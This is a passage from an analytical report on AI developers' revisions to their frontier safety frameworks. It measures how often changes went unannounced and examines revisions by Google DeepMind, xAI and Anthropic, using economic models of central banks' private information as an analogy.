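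A trusting reader and a distrustful one can therefore both reason correctly from a weakened requirement and still disagree widely. Given the stronger sign, even the trusting reader would consider the distrustful reading more likely than not.

Five independent signs, each as weak as the one in the top row, would together raise an observer's confidence in the reading they support from 50% to 81%. But signs from a single revision are seldom independent. Vaguer wording, a shorter list of examples and a softer verb may all come from one editor trying to shorten the document, and counting them separately would overstate the evidence.

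Companies also know what their critics look for. Any reassuring sign that is easy to produce, such as a well-written explanation, will appear whether a revision reflects learning or a loosened commitment, so observers will soon learn very little from it.

### When both readings are true

A company may relax a commitment because it has discovered that keeping it has much bigger drawbacks than expected. This is learning if the company found out how the commitment works in practice, for example that its filters block vaccine researchers and hardly slow down an attacker. The company learned very little if it found that a pause would let a rival launch first, since anyone could have foreseen that when the company made the commitment. The size of a foreseeable drawback might still be new evidence, but a company that relies on this should be able to show what it originally expected.

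Allowing for mixed motives can also change which reading the evidence supports. Suppose a company names a specific test that failed, and the old rule was about to block a launch. Suppose too, again with invented numbers, that the failed test has a probability of 0.6 under learning and 0.1 under loosening, while the blocked launch has a probability of 0.1 under learning and 0.6 under loosening. If these are the only two readings and they start out equally likely, they remain equally likely after both signs are counted. Now add a third reading, in which both motives were at work and each sign has a probability of 0.6. If all three readings start out equally likely and the signs are independent under each, the probability of the mixed reading rises to 75%.

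In a mixed case, it's more useful to ask whether the evidence justified the size of the company's change. A failed test is a reason to replace the test, but a much weaker reason to remove the safeguard that depended on it.

### What outsiders cannot see

A company's best evidence for changing its safety framework may be secret, because test results can reveal how to misuse a model and unreleased models are commercial secrets. Economists have studied this problem in central banks, starting with Matthew Canzoneri's *Monetary Policy Games and the Role of Private Information* (working paper 1984, journal article 1985).

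Canzoneri begins with a familiar dispute over why the money supply has grown faster than planned. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, says that people want to hold more money and that it is supplying this money to keep prices stable. Its critics say it is letting inflation rise to create jobs. They can't settle the dispute because the Fed's claim rests on its own forecast of the demand for money, which outsiders can't verify.

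*Strategic Considerations in Monetary Policy with Private Information* (Oh and Garfinkel, 1990) works through a slightly altered version of his model. The bank wants stable inflation, but it also wants output to be higher than the economy can sustain, and only unexpected inflation can raise it that far. The best policy sets money growth equal to the inflation target plus the forecast rise in money demand. With invented figures, a 2% target and a 1% forecast give 3% money growth.

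In the model, a bank that yields to temptation adds a further A ÷ (1 + f) to money growth, where A is the extra output it wants and f is the weight it puts on stable inflation relative to output. If A is 4 and f is 1, the bank adds two percentage points, and money grows by 5%. The bank can hide this by announcing that it expects money demand to rise by 3% instead of 1%, so that it appears to follow the rule exactly. If money demand then rises by 1.5%, the public can't tell whether the bank honestly forecast 3% and was wrong, or forecast 1% and lied.

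But workers soon expect the bank to give in, so they ask for higher wages. In the model, average inflation rises by A ÷ f, here four points, and output is no higher than before. Even a truthful announcement wouldn't help, because people have no reason to believe it. Reputation could discipline a bank without secrets, but it no longer works well here because people can check whether the bank acted on its announced forecast but not whether that was its real forecast.

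When an AI developer has sound but secret reasons for revising its framework, outsiders can check whether the stated reason would support the change, but not whether it is true. A sceptical public will therefore discount honest revisions along with dishonest ones, so an honest developer has as much reason as anyone to want its claims checked.

Oh and Garfinkel conclude that an enforceable rule has to ignore the bank's private forecast. It might, for example, require the money supply to grow by 2% every year, whatever the bank expects. This removes the temptation, but the bank can no longer respond when demand really changes. Such a rule is worth adopting if the temptation is strong and the forecast adds little. For safety frameworks, the equivalent would be a text that nobody could revise. Outsiders could rely on it, but it would keep all the mistakes of 2023.

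Later economists looked for a middle ground between fixed rules and full discretion. In *The Optimal Degree of Discretion in Monetary Policy*, Athey, Atkeson and Kehoe (2005) found that the best arrangement is a legal cap on inflation, with the central bank free to choose below it. The stronger the bank's temptation to inflate, the less freedom it should have. In *A Theory of Dynamic Inflation Targets*, Clayton and Schaab (2023) let the bank change its own target if it does so one period in advance. For AI, the equivalent of the cap might be a minimum level of protection that the developer cannot revise away. The equivalent of advance notice might be to trust a change more when it comes well before any model it would apply to. But in these economic models a government or legislature sets the limits, whereas AI developers still write most of their own.

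A developer's appeal to secret evidence also deserves less deference as outsiders learn more. The Federal Reserve's forecasts beat those of commercial forecasters between 1970 and 1991, but D'Agostino and Whelan, in *Federal Reserve Information During the Great Moderation*, found that over the next decade it kept this advantage only for inflation forecasts a very short time ahead. An AI developer probably has its greatest information advantage just before it releases a model. After that, outsiders can run their own tests, and if the developer relaxed a rule because of secret results, those tests should show similar results. However, they can only confirm what the model is able to do. A rule about catastrophes may be inadequate for years without any visible sign, whereas inflation forecasts can be checked against monthly statistics.

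### Predictions under each reading

The table lists what an observer should expect to find under each reading. Timing is hard to interpret because both readings predict revisions at about the same time. A rule becomes burdensome as models near its threshold, which is also when the developer finds out whether its tests work. Normalised deviance does not fit neatly into either column, because the text changes after practice has already changed, perhaps with no launch depending on the change. Decoupling may show up only in conduct, with no change to the text.

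| Evidence | If the developer learned | If the developer loosened a costly duty | Why the evidence may mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | A requirement that failed gives way to another with the same aim, and outsiders can still check the limits. | Duties on present models shrink or become vague, while similar duties reappear for future models. | Early rules may have been too strict, and some safeguards may suit only stronger models. |
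| Reasons | The developer names an error and the evidence for it, and outside tests later agree. | The developer gives general reasons, such as flexibility, or doesn't mention the change. | Explanations are cheap, and good evidence may have to stay secret. |
| Timing | The change follows a finding and, where possible, comes well before a model to which it would apply. | The change comes when the old rule is about to delay or block a launch. | Models near a threshold produce both the evidence and the cost. |
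| Competitor clauses | The clause requires evidence that rivals' models have made the safeguard less useful, and the safeguard returns if that changes. | The developer alone judges what rivals are doing, and safeguards can only go down. | A rival's equally dangerous model may really reduce what one developer's safeguards can achieve. |
| Conduct | The developer keeps to the new rule when it delays a launch or loses customers. | The developer rewrites or ignores the new rule the next time it becomes costly. | The rule may not be costly for years, and outsiders may never hear of a launch that the developer called off. |

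## What changed in the text, and what developers said had changed

Anyone can compare the old and new versions of a framework, but the work is slow because a commitment may move to another section with a softer verb, or disappear in an edit that looks like tidying. Zhu compared versions for seven developers and checked each change against what the developer had told its readers. Stelling and colleagues looked more closely at two 2025 revisions, one by Google DeepMind and one by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company.

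### Tracing commitments from one version to the next

Zhu collected every public version of the twelve developers' frameworks up to September 2026. Seven of the developers had revised their frameworks, nineteen times in total. Zhu traced twelve of these revisions commitment by commitment, leaving out Google DeepMind's first revision and six smaller ones by Anthropic.

Zhu counted as a commitment any statement in which a developer binds itself to a practice, whether with "must" or only with "may". A plain description such as "we test models before release" counts as the strongest kind, because policies usually state their standing rules that way. Zhu looked for each old commitment in the new version and recorded it as retained, strengthened, weakened, removed or relocated, and recorded new commitments as added. A relocated commitment now appears only in a companion document or among recommendations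 that don't bind the company. A commitment that became stricter in one respect and looser in another counts as weakened. The twelve revisions produced 710 entries.

A change is material if it alters at least one of six things: what the commitment covers, its threshold or trigger, who has to act, how strongly the wording binds them, what the developer discloses, or what follows from a result. Changing "will" to "may" is therefore material, but renumbering a section isn't. Dropping an item from a list is material if the list begins with "including", because the developer had promised to cover that item, but not if it begins with "for example", because the commitment still holds without it.

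Zhu then asked what someone would learn from the developer's own account of the revision and nothing else. Anthropic's version 3.0 supplies an example of each possible answer:

- **Announced:** Anthropic dropped a promise to delete a model's weights as a last resort. Its announcement didn't mention this promise, but it did explain that the company was giving up its hardest unilateral commitments as a group, so a reader would know which way things had moved.
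- **Partially announced:** The old policy required a full reassessment once a model's "effective compute", roughly the amount of training behind it, had grown fourfold. Anthropic announced a new schedule of risk reports but didn't mention that the old trigger had gone.
- **Silent:** Anthropic had promised to keep a list of capabilities that might need more than ASL-2 safeguards. The promise disappeared, and nothing in the announcement pointed to it.

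The silent revision rate is the share of material changes that the account doesn't identify. If A, P and S are the numbers of announced, partially announced and silent changes, and M is their total, then

strict rate = (S + P) ÷ M

lenient rate = S ÷ M.

Anthropic's version 3.0 made 86 material changes. Anthropic announced 28 of them, partially announced 31 and made 27 silently. The lenient rate of unannounced changes counts only the silent ones and is 27 ÷ 86 = 0.31. The strict rate adds the partially announced ones and is (27 + 31) ÷ 86 = 0.67. A reader who relied on Anthropic's account would have known where to look for the partially announced changes but not what had changed, and would not have known where to look for the silent ones.

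### How much the accounts left out

Eight of the twelve revisions came with some account of the changes. The table gives Zhu's counts for them.

| Revision | Weakened, removed or relocated | Strengthened | Added | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | 47 | 10 | 22 | 0.56 | 0.15 |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | 56 | 4 | 26 | 0.67 | 0.31 |
| OpenAI 1 to 2 | 30 | 2 | 10 | 0.57 | 0.24 |
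| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | 17 | 7 | 8 | 0.75 | 0.41 |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 0.48 | 0.11 |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | 11 | 13 | 57 | 0.67 | 0.42 |
| Microsoft 2025 to 2026 | 9 | 4 | 8 | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | 11 | 4 | 9 | 0.71 | 0.25 |
| All eight | 187 | 54 | 151 | 0.64 | 0.30 |

Overall, 64% of material changes were silent under the strict definition and 30% under the lenient one. The difference comes from changes that were partly announced, about a third of the total, where the developer named the general subject but did not say how it had changed.

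These rates depend on how finely the coder divides the text. A developer that describes changes theme by theme will look worse if the coder splits each theme into ten commitments. When Zhu counted whole sections and treated a section as announced if the developer had announced any change in it, the strict rate fell to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%. Even by this generous count, about half of the changed sections lacked a full announcement.

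Longer accounts of the changes didn't help much. Anthropic's account of version 3.0 ran to 14,274 words, mostly about its reasons, and contained only three separately listed items. Across the eight revisions, the strict rate fell as the number of listed items rose (a rank correlation of −0.58) and was much more weakly correlated with the number of words (−0.24). Eight revisions are too few to estimate either correlation precisely, but the pattern makes sense because a long essay can explain candidly and persuasively why a policy needed to change without identifying the sentences that were removed.

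The twelve-item list of changes that OpenAI published with version 2 of its Preparedness Framework leaves out a weakened commitment. OpenAI had committed to keep giving outside researchers and governments access for testing, but version 2 has only a discretionary clause about third-party evaluation.

The most complete kind of account is a redline, a copy of the new text with every insertion and deletion marked. Anthropic has published one for five of its revisions, and no other developer has published any. Zhu traced the change from version 3.0 to 3.1 in full and found five material changes among 61 commitments. The redline showed all five, while Anthropic's two written summaries fully announced only three. But a redline marks a corrected date in the same way as a lost safeguard, and it doesn't show whether a commitment became stronger or weaker. It also works best on small edits. Anthropic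 didn't publish one for version 3.0, its largest revision, and a redline of a complete rewrite would probably have marked nearly every line as changed.

Some changes escape all of these methods. Zhu found nine cases in which a company had replaced the file on its website without giving it a new version number. Most of the differences were trivial, such as a corrected surname. Two were material, both in a Meta file from March 2025. One narrowed the framework's scope from models that match or exceed the most advanced systems to only those that exceed them. By contrast, Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, a separate document written for regulators, has a changelog covering four versions, but Anthropic has withdrawn the first three, so nobody outside the company can check the changelog against them.

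xAI published no account of any of its four revisions, so its silent revision rate is undefined, and the averages leave out the developer that told its readers least. If all of xAI's material changes counted as silent, the overall strict rate would rise to about 71% and the lenient rate to about 43%.

A legal duty to explain revisions doesn't appear to have changed much so far. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish a justification within thirty days of materially modifying their frameworks. The strict rate was 60% for the three revisions before that date and 67% for the five after it. Eight revisions are far too few to show that the law failed. But a developer can write a justification without listing the changes, so Zhu proposes a duty to list them.

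### Why a majority of weakenings settles little

Across all twelve revisions, 230 of the 306 material changes to existing commitments (75%) weakened, removed or relocated the commitment. The share stays between 67% and 78% when any one developer is excluded. This looks like strong evidence that developers loosened their commitments, and critics are likely to cite it that way.

The 75% figure includes removed commitments but leaves out 173 added ones, which Zhu reports separately because they have no earlier version to compare with. With additions included, weakenings make up about 48% of all material changes. Excluding Meta's 2026 revision, which contributed 57 of the additions, the share is 55%.

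It may be fairer to count only the commitments that stayed in the framework, leaving out additions and removals. In the eight revisions with an account, 148 of these became weaker and 54 became stronger, so 73% of the changes were weakenings, close to the original figure. Developers mostly weakened the existing commitments they changed, but they also added many new ones.

Counting commitments cannot show whether the new promises make up for the old ones, because a promise to pause training counts the same as a promise to hold a regular discussion of how the framework could improve. Under Zhu's rule, 54 changes that both strengthened and weakened commitments are counted as weakened, although excluding them only lowers the weakened share from 75% to 70%.

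Even if three-quarters of the changes were clear weakenings, learning could explain them, because a developer that starts with cautious guesses may relax many of them in good faith. Google DeepMind, for example, noted in version 2.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) that it had chosen conservative thresholds and that it was unclear how far they would translate into real harm. Loosened commitments would also produce mostly weakenings, so finding a majority of them does little to show which explanation is right.

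### Silence and direction

On the strict definition, developers did not announce 70% of weakenings (130 of 187), compared with 52% of strengthenings (28 of 54).

A developer that relaxed a rule because of something it learned has good reason to say so, since the finding is its best defence and critics who compare the texts will discover the change anyway. If revisions reflect learning, we would expect developers to announce weakenings at least as readily as strengthenings. Developers would prefer not to draw attention to a rule they relaxed because it had become a burden. The observed gap in what developers announced is therefore more likely if they were loosening their commitments, whereas a simple majority of weakenings is likely under either explanation.

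Meta and Microsoft differed in how plainly they disclosed weakened commitments. When Meta revised its framework in 2026, it wrote in the changelog that its response to high-risk models had changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". Microsoft made a smaller change. It had promised to discuss improvements to its framework every six months, and it changed this to at least every twelve. Its changelog described the change as "Adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations". The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires an assessment at least once a year, so Microsoft had apparently reduced a voluntary promise to the legal minimum. Someone reading only the changelog could easily have assumed that the law had made the company do more.

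Most of the gap comes from wording like Microsoft's. Under the lenient definition, which accepts any mention of the subject, 33% of weakenings and 30% of strengthenings were silent. When developers loosened something, they were about as likely as usual to mention the subject but less likely to make the direction of the change clear.

There may also be innocent explanations. Under Zhu's rules, when a developer says it has tightened a group of commitments, every strengthening in the group counts as announced, but any weakening counts as only partially announced. A single optimistic sentence can therefore produce several silent weakenings, even if its author was honestly summarising the general trend. Changelog writers may also favour new material, as Zhu suggests. New features tend to have names and headings, whereas an editor who shortens a paragraph may not notice that one of the deleted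 phrases was a commitment. If a revision strengthened a commitment in one respect and weakened it in another, the developer may have announced only the change it intended. Any of these would mislead readers as much as deliberate concealment.

The statistical evidence is suggestive. A standard test puts the probability of such a gap arising by chance at about 1 in 45, but it treats every change as independent, and changes from the same revision share an announcement and probably an author. Comparing whole revisions is safer. In seven of the eight, the developer left a larger share of weakenings than of strengthenings unmentioned. The reverse was true of Anthropic's first revision. If each revision were equally likely to go either way, seven or more would lean this way about 3.5% of the time. But four of the eight contained four or fewer strengthenings, and in Anthropic's version 3.0 the difference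 was only two percentage points.

Additions weaken the case a little further. Under the strict definition, 62% of them were silent, although developers who were simply advertising good news should have announced their new commitments especially well. Grouping additions with strengthenings brings the silent share of good news to 60% and narrows the gap from 18 points to 10.

The coding is least reliable on whether developers announced a change, which is where the gap appears. Zhu, who also designed the rules and held the hypothesis, was the only human coder. Claude models, made by Anthropic, one of the developers in the study, did the first pass and the repeat runs. Two other Claude models then independently coded a sample of fifty entries. They agreed closely with Zhu on whether a commitment had changed and in which direction, scoring above 0.9 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and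 0 is what chance would produce. On whether the developer had announced the change, they scored only about 0.6, below the 0.667 that methodologists usually require for even tentative conclusions. Nearly all the disagreements were about whether a change was announced or partially announced.

Rechecking also lowered the lenient rate from 53% to 30%, because Zhu reclassified many silent changes as partially announced. The strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%, and the gap between weakenings and strengthenings remained after every round. Developers therefore seem to describe strengthenings somewhat better than weakenings. Finding out why a developer made a particular change requires looking at the revision itself.

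### Google DeepMind's version 3.0

Google DeepMind published version 3.0 of its framework in September 2025, seven months after version 2.0. Stelling and colleagues, who were scoring frameworks at the time, compared the two texts and found several places where version 3.0 was less specific or less firm. The table below includes some of these changes and others visible in the documents, some of which made the text more specific or firmer. Two rows mention a safety case, which is a structured argument that a model's risks are low enough.

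| Subject | Version 2.0 (February 2025) | Version 3.0 (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold for speeding up AI research | The model "can or has been used" to speed up AI progress substantially, for example to twice the 2020–2024 rate | The model "has been used" to speed up progress substantially from "historical rates" |
| Threshold for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons | Significant help for a low-resourced actor, substantially increasing the ability to cause mass casualties | Help for low- to medium-resourced actors in "reference scenarios", adding expected harm "at severe scale" |
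| Thresholds for cyberattacks | Two, one of them set at a tenfold reduction in an attacker's costs or resources | One, with no figure |
| Safety case after release | "Will be updated" | "May be updated if deemed necessary" |
| Who approves | Three named councils | The "appropriate governance function" |
| Releases that need an approved safety case | Public releases without significant restrictions | All external releases and, for models that reach the AI research thresholds, large internal deployments |
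| Halting work | A response plan may put release or development on hold | No such sentence |

The first row is the best-known example. The revision removed the "2x" figure, which Zhu treats as a weakening. One could object that "2x" followed "e.g." and was never a firm limit, and that Zhu's own rules treat such examples as illustrations. The revision also removed the fixed baseline. Suppose, hypothetically, that AI progress ran at a steady pace from 2020 to 2024, at 1.5 times that pace in 2025 and at 2.2 times that pace in 2026. The 2026 pace clearly exceeds the doubling given as an example in the old text, but under the new text the company could compare 2026 with 2025, find an increase of less than 50%, and decide that this was not substantial.

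Removing "can" may matter more than either. Previously, a model met the threshold if it could speed up AI research, even if no one had yet used it that way. Now the speed-up must already have happened. The framework still has alert thresholds, which should give earlier warning, but these depend on evaluations that the company designs and can adjust.

Other changes were stricter. Version 2.0 required an approved safety case only before a general public release, so the company could have given a dangerous model to a limited group of customers without one. The September version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) required a safety case for limited releases too, and extended the reviews to some uses inside Google. It also added a threshold for models that can manipulate people on a large scale. It removed a sentence that had made the company's adoption of its own protocols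 depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones, but it also allowed more explicitly for marginal risk.

The company's public account, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025), covers the stricter changes well, describing the manipulation threshold and the reviews of internal deployments in some detail. It says the company "sharpened" the definitions of the existing thresholds to identify the threats that deserve the most rigorous treatment. It also mentions lessons from earlier versions but doesn't name any. In version 3.0, the framework's "Past Updates and Changes" section lists only the dates of the two earlier versions. By Zhu's count, the developer fully announced none of the revision's 17 weakenings.

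"Sharpened" could fairly describe what Google DeepMind thought it was doing. If the February thresholds were deliberately cautious, experience would ordinarily lead the company to narrow them to the gravest threats. Expected harm is also arguably a better measure than whether a model gives significant help, because it accounts for how likely an attack is. But the company doesn't describe the reference scenarios in the framework, so outsiders can't use the new definition to judge a model. A company that revises its framework because of what it has learned should leave outsiders able to check the limit, or at least explain why they no longer can.

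Google DeepMind had given such explanations before, in footnotes to version 2.0. It said there that it had removed autonomy as a risk category, and explained that its new section on deceptive AI covered most of the same danger. It also explained why it had replaced its old deployment levels. Each note took only a few lines, so the difficulty of writing them doesn't explain why version 3.0 has nothing similar.

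The removal of the councils' names is harder to connect with learning about AI risk. A mundane explanation is that large companies reorganise often, and a general term saves them from having to correct the document each time. Google doesn't seem to be keeping the names secret, because its report on responsible AI (Google, 2026) named a Launch Review forum that approves Google DeepMind's model releases and an AGI Futures Council that includes members of Alphabet's board. Readers can't tell, however, whether either of them is the "appropriate governance function" that has to approve a safety case.

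Stelling and colleagues lowered Google DeepMind's scores for monitoring, threshold definitions, risk tolerance and internal challenge because of the revision. The company scored 20% overall and 12% for governance. A company that copied the best governance provision from each of its peers would have scored 75%, so clearer rules on who decides were possible in 2025. However, these scores rate only the documents, and firm wording earns a higher score. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company can soften its text without changing its practice, and that some of the changes may have corrected badly calibrated promises.

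### xAI's disappearing thresholds

xAI's first framework, from February 2025, was a draft. In it, xAI's *RMF Draft* (2025) listed tests of dangerous knowledge and put a placeholder where each threshold would go, promising to set the real figures in a future version. For a test of practical virology the placeholder was "X% (e.g. 15%)". Expert virologists averaged 22.1% on that test, and the best language model of January 2025 had already reached 35.4%. A leading model would therefore have gone well past the example figure unless safeguards held its score down.

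The final version, published in August, covered thresholds and procedures that xAI (2025) said it "may utilize". Stelling and colleagues report that it dropped the draft's specific capability thresholds, and that Grok 4, which xAI had released in July, exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattack skills. This sequence fits the loosening reading well, since xAI removed the cyberattack thresholds a month after releasing a model that exceeded them. But they were examples in a draft, and xAI had said the final numbers were still to come, so dropping them broke no settled rule. To be released under the August framework, a model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries and be dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK. The framework gave no thresholds for the tests of dangerous knowledge listed in the draft.

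The wording of other commitments changed more clearly. In February, xAI committed to having outside experts test its safeguards by attacking them. The August text said only that xAI "may" give vetted outsiders unredacted versions of its publications. xAI had also promised to notify law enforcement immediately in certain emergencies, and the new text said that it may notify them. xAI did not explain this change, and it is hard to see what it could have learned in six months that made prompt notification a bad idea. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, from the newsletter AI Lab Watch, also objected that the August text left it unclear whether "deployment" included xAI's internal use of its models.

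Stelling and colleagues gave xAI 16% overall and 5% for its treatment of risks, the lowest of the twelve in that area. Zhu counted 17 weakenings, 10 strengthenings and 7 additions in xAI's August revision. There was no changelog, so readers would have had to find the strengthenings as well as the weakenings on their own, and we can't tell from its absence which changes the company preferred to hide.

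xAI has since revised the framework twice more. The version of December 2025 kept the limit on dishonesty. That is a very lenient standard, but outsiders could check it. In June 2026 the number disappeared, and the new text refers to acceptance criteria for each "systemic risk" without giving a figure. xAI (2026) took some of its new terminology from the European Union's code of practice, as a footnote in the document explains. Here the rewriting may have had more to do with regulators' vocabulary than with evidence or cost. Whatever the reason, a weak rule that people could check gave way to one that they can't.

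### A revision that mostly tightened

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, April 2026) is the clearest counterexample to the claim that safety frameworks have steadily weakened. It introduced "tracked" capability levels, which trigger an assessment when a model could cause significant but less than severe harm. It also raised the recommended security for models that reach the misuse thresholds to a new level, 2+. Level 2+ adds protection against insiders and well-funded criminal groups to the second security level defined by the research organisation RAND. Zhu counted 10 strengthenings, 11 additions and 6 weakenings.

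This time the company included a list of six changes in the document, and the strict silent revision rate, 48%, was the lowest of the eight. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an assessment by a member of GovAI, called the revision "a meaningful improvement" but noted that the new governance section is thin. That section contains no information about who can block a release or what happens when internal teams disagree.

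Whether or not version 3.1 reflects learning, it shows that Google DeepMind was willing to write stricter rules, but how much those rules will constrain the company is uncertain. The company can accept a lower level of security if it judges this adequate, for instance because of "mitigations already in place", so an outsider can't tell whether level 2+ required any new work. The revision also did not restore what version 3.0 had removed. The framework still measures progress against "historical rates", safety cases still "may" be updated, and the councils are still unnamed.

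The company's list of changes also omits some revisions that tightened the framework and some that loosened it. In version 3.0, the company would accept a model's risk if, "for example", certain conditions held. In version 3.1 it deleted those two words, which turned the examples into requirements, but it didn't list the change. Among the looser changes, a promise to update the framework at least once a year became a promise to review it. That is sensible enough, since a good rule shouldn't have to change every year, but it is a smaller promise. A new footnote also lets the company skip the full capability assessment before giving a model to a small group of trusted testers, if the governance function finds the remaining risk acceptable. In the closest item on its list, the company mentions only "more detail" on the risk management process.

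By Zhu's strict definition, all 6 weakenings in version 3.1 were silent, compared with 2 of the 10 strengthenings. This is the widest gap in any of the eight revisions, and it occurred in the one that tightened the most. Six cases are very few, but the innocent explanations for the pattern are more plausible if a company that evidently meant mainly to add protections described its changes in the same lopsided way as companies that were mostly relaxing their protections.

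## Stated reasons and timing: Anthropic's rewrites of October 2024 and May 2025

Comparing two versions of a framework can show that a developer weakened a duty, but not why. The developer usually gives a reason, which an outsider can test without knowing anyone's motives. The reason is evidence of institutional learning if it cites something relevant to the changed rule that the developer observed after publishing the old version. A reason the developer could equally have given when it wrote the old rule fails this test, however sensible it is. So does a general wish for flexibility, which would justify relaxing any rule at any time.

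Anthropic's version 2.0, of 15 October 2024, suits this test because the company had used its first policy for about thirteen months and gave a fairly frank account of how that had gone. Version 2.2, of 14 May 2025, raises a question about timing because Anthropic used it to narrow a security requirement eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4, the first model it launched under that requirement.

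### What version 2.0 changed

In version 1.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, AI Safety Levels described both models and safeguards. In version 2.0 (2024), they describe only safeguards, and separate capability thresholds determine which safeguards a model needs. A model that crosses one threshold may therefore need stricter security without also needing stricter filters.

Anthropic kept the threshold for weapons close to the old one but changed the threshold for autonomy a great deal. In 2023 it required ASL-3 for any model that showed early signs of being able to replicate itself without human help, which it defined as a 50% success rate on a list of tasks. Version 2.0 replaced this trigger with a "checkpoint", which a model reaches when it can do a wide range of software tasks that would take an expert two to eight hours. A model at the checkpoint gets further tests, and Anthropic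 aims to have ASL-3 security in place, or nearly so, by then.

ASL-3 security became mandatory only at a new and much higher threshold, for models that can fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic or dramatically speed up AI progress. Anthropic estimated that the effective compute of leading models had grown about 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024. A model would meet the second condition if it caused two years of such growth in one year, roughly a thousandfold increase (35 × 35).

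Anthropic also relaxed its testing rules. It still required comprehensive tests whenever effective compute had grown fourfold, but it extended the other trigger from three months of improvements to a trained model to six. It dropped a rule about using 1% of compute to draw out a model's abilities, along with a sixfold safety margin that was meant to ensure a model would be flagged while still well short of a threshold. It replaced specific ASL-3 controls with general standards, such as being "highly protected" against most attackers who try to steal the weights. It published detailed plans for meeting these standards but called them non-binding. By Zhu's count, most of the existing commitments that changed in this revision became weaker.

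### Four admitted lapses

In *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), Anthropic concluded from its first year under the policy that it needed more flexibility and better tracking of its own compliance. It based the first conclusion on four cases, described on the policy's web page, in which it had fallen short of the earlier version.

Anthropic had finished one round of evaluations three days late. It had replaced the placeholder tasks in its autonomy tests without updating the policy, although the old text could be read as requiring an update. Some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. In one area of risk, the tests were not designed to establish the sixfold margin, because Anthropic could not predict it with confidence using its methods.

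Anthropic judged that all four lapses it admitted posed minimal risk. It described them in enough detail to check them against the new rules. In three cases, it changed the rule so that similar conduct would comply in future. In the fourth, the missing techniques, it relied on changing its practice, by tracking such gaps systematically.

Changing the rule may have been right each time. In the case of the testing interval, a three-day delay would justify a short grace period, but hardly another three months. Anthropic's better reason was that the old deadline made teams run frequent tests when they should have been running thorough ones and improving their methods. The added risk from waiting longer was also probably modest. Anthropic informally estimated that improvements made after a model's initial training were worth a threefold increase in compute per year. At that rate, they would equal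 a factor of about 1.3 after three months and 1.7 after six, both well below the fourfold growth that triggers a test by itself.

Anthropic's decision to drop the sixfold margin is harder to judge. Anthropic found that it could not measure the margin, which was a good reason to drop it. But since it could not tell how close a model was to a threshold, it could also have applied the stricter safeguards sooner. It chose instead to forecast informally how much its models would improve before the next round of tests. The evidence showed that the old rule didn't work, but not that these forecasts were the right replacement.

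### Which changes had a lesson behind them

The table sorts the main changes in version 2.0. A change is "unexplained" if Anthropic cited no observation as a reason for it, even if it offered an argument.

| Change | Anthropic's reason | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Six months between comprehensive tests, up from three | Frequent deadlines crowded out thorough testing | Supported by a reported lesson |
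| Informal forecasts replace the sixfold margin | Its methods could not predict the margin | Supported by a reported lesson |
| A general case that a model is far from the thresholds replaces prespecified tests | The most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one | Supported by a reported lesson |
| New procedures for reporting and reviewing compliance | Its first compliance review found lapses | Supported by a reported lesson |
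| No fixed share of compute for drawing out abilities | Specific methods may become outdated | Flexibility only |
| General standards replace lists of ASL-3 controls | Room to adapt as understanding improves | Flexibility only |
| Different safeguards for trusted users | Room to tailor safeguards to the setting | Flexibility only |
| Thresholds separated from safeguards | More targeted use of safeguards | Flexibility only |
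| Early signs of self-replication no longer trigger ASL-3 | Anthropic now believes that they do not call for it | Unexplained |
| New threshold for automated AI research | Such models could outpace efforts to assess them | Unexplained |
| ASL-2 security no longer covers distillation, in which an attacker trains a copy on a model's answers | Models under ASL-2 are not yet dangerous enough | Unexplained |
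| Wider competitor clause | None in the changelog | Unexplained |

A change that fails this test can still be good. The threshold for automated research filled a serious gap, although the argument for it was already available in 2023. The argument about distillation was also available then, since ASL-2 was always meant for models below the dangerous thresholds.

The self-replication change matters most, and it comes closest to passing. In the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic admits that the old trigger was a stopgap, adopted while the company developed a better sense of the threats. Anthropic therefore stated which assumption it had given up, but it did not publish the analysis that changed its mind, so outsiders can't tell whether that analysis was sound.

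Nearly all the supported changes concern how Anthropic tests its models, while the others mostly concern when stricter safeguards apply and what they must include. This division makes sense because by October 2024 Anthropic had spent a year running tests, but none of its models had yet needed ASL-3. Its teams had presumably learned something from the ASL-3 controls they were building, but Anthropic rewrote the old requirements without having learned how well they worked in operation.

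### SaferAI's objection

On 23 October 2024, eight days after the release of version 2.0, SaferAI called the update a step backwards and lowered its score for Anthropic's policy from 2.2 to 1.9 out of 5. It mainly objected that Anthropic had replaced precise definitions with qualitative descriptions. SaferAI contrasted the old 50% success rate with the new threshold about automating a researcher, and pointed out that Anthropic now described the goals of its safeguards instead of the safeguards themselves. It had expected the policy to become more specific as the company's risk management matured. With more room to decide whether a model had reached a threshold, Anthropic could shift its standards as competition increased.

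The precision of the old 50% pass mark mattered less than this suggests, because the mark applied to tasks that Anthropic regarded as placeholders and had already replaced with tests it considered better. Outsiders can check whether a model meets a clear pass mark, but if the test is poor, that may not protect them from much.

Yet Anthropic had reason to replace a bad measure, not just drop it, and could have published the better tests with a new pass mark. SaferAI was right that version 2.0 left outsiders with less to check. The thousandfold figure doesn't help them, because they can't calculate effective compute. Anthropic itself said that how to track it was an open research question.

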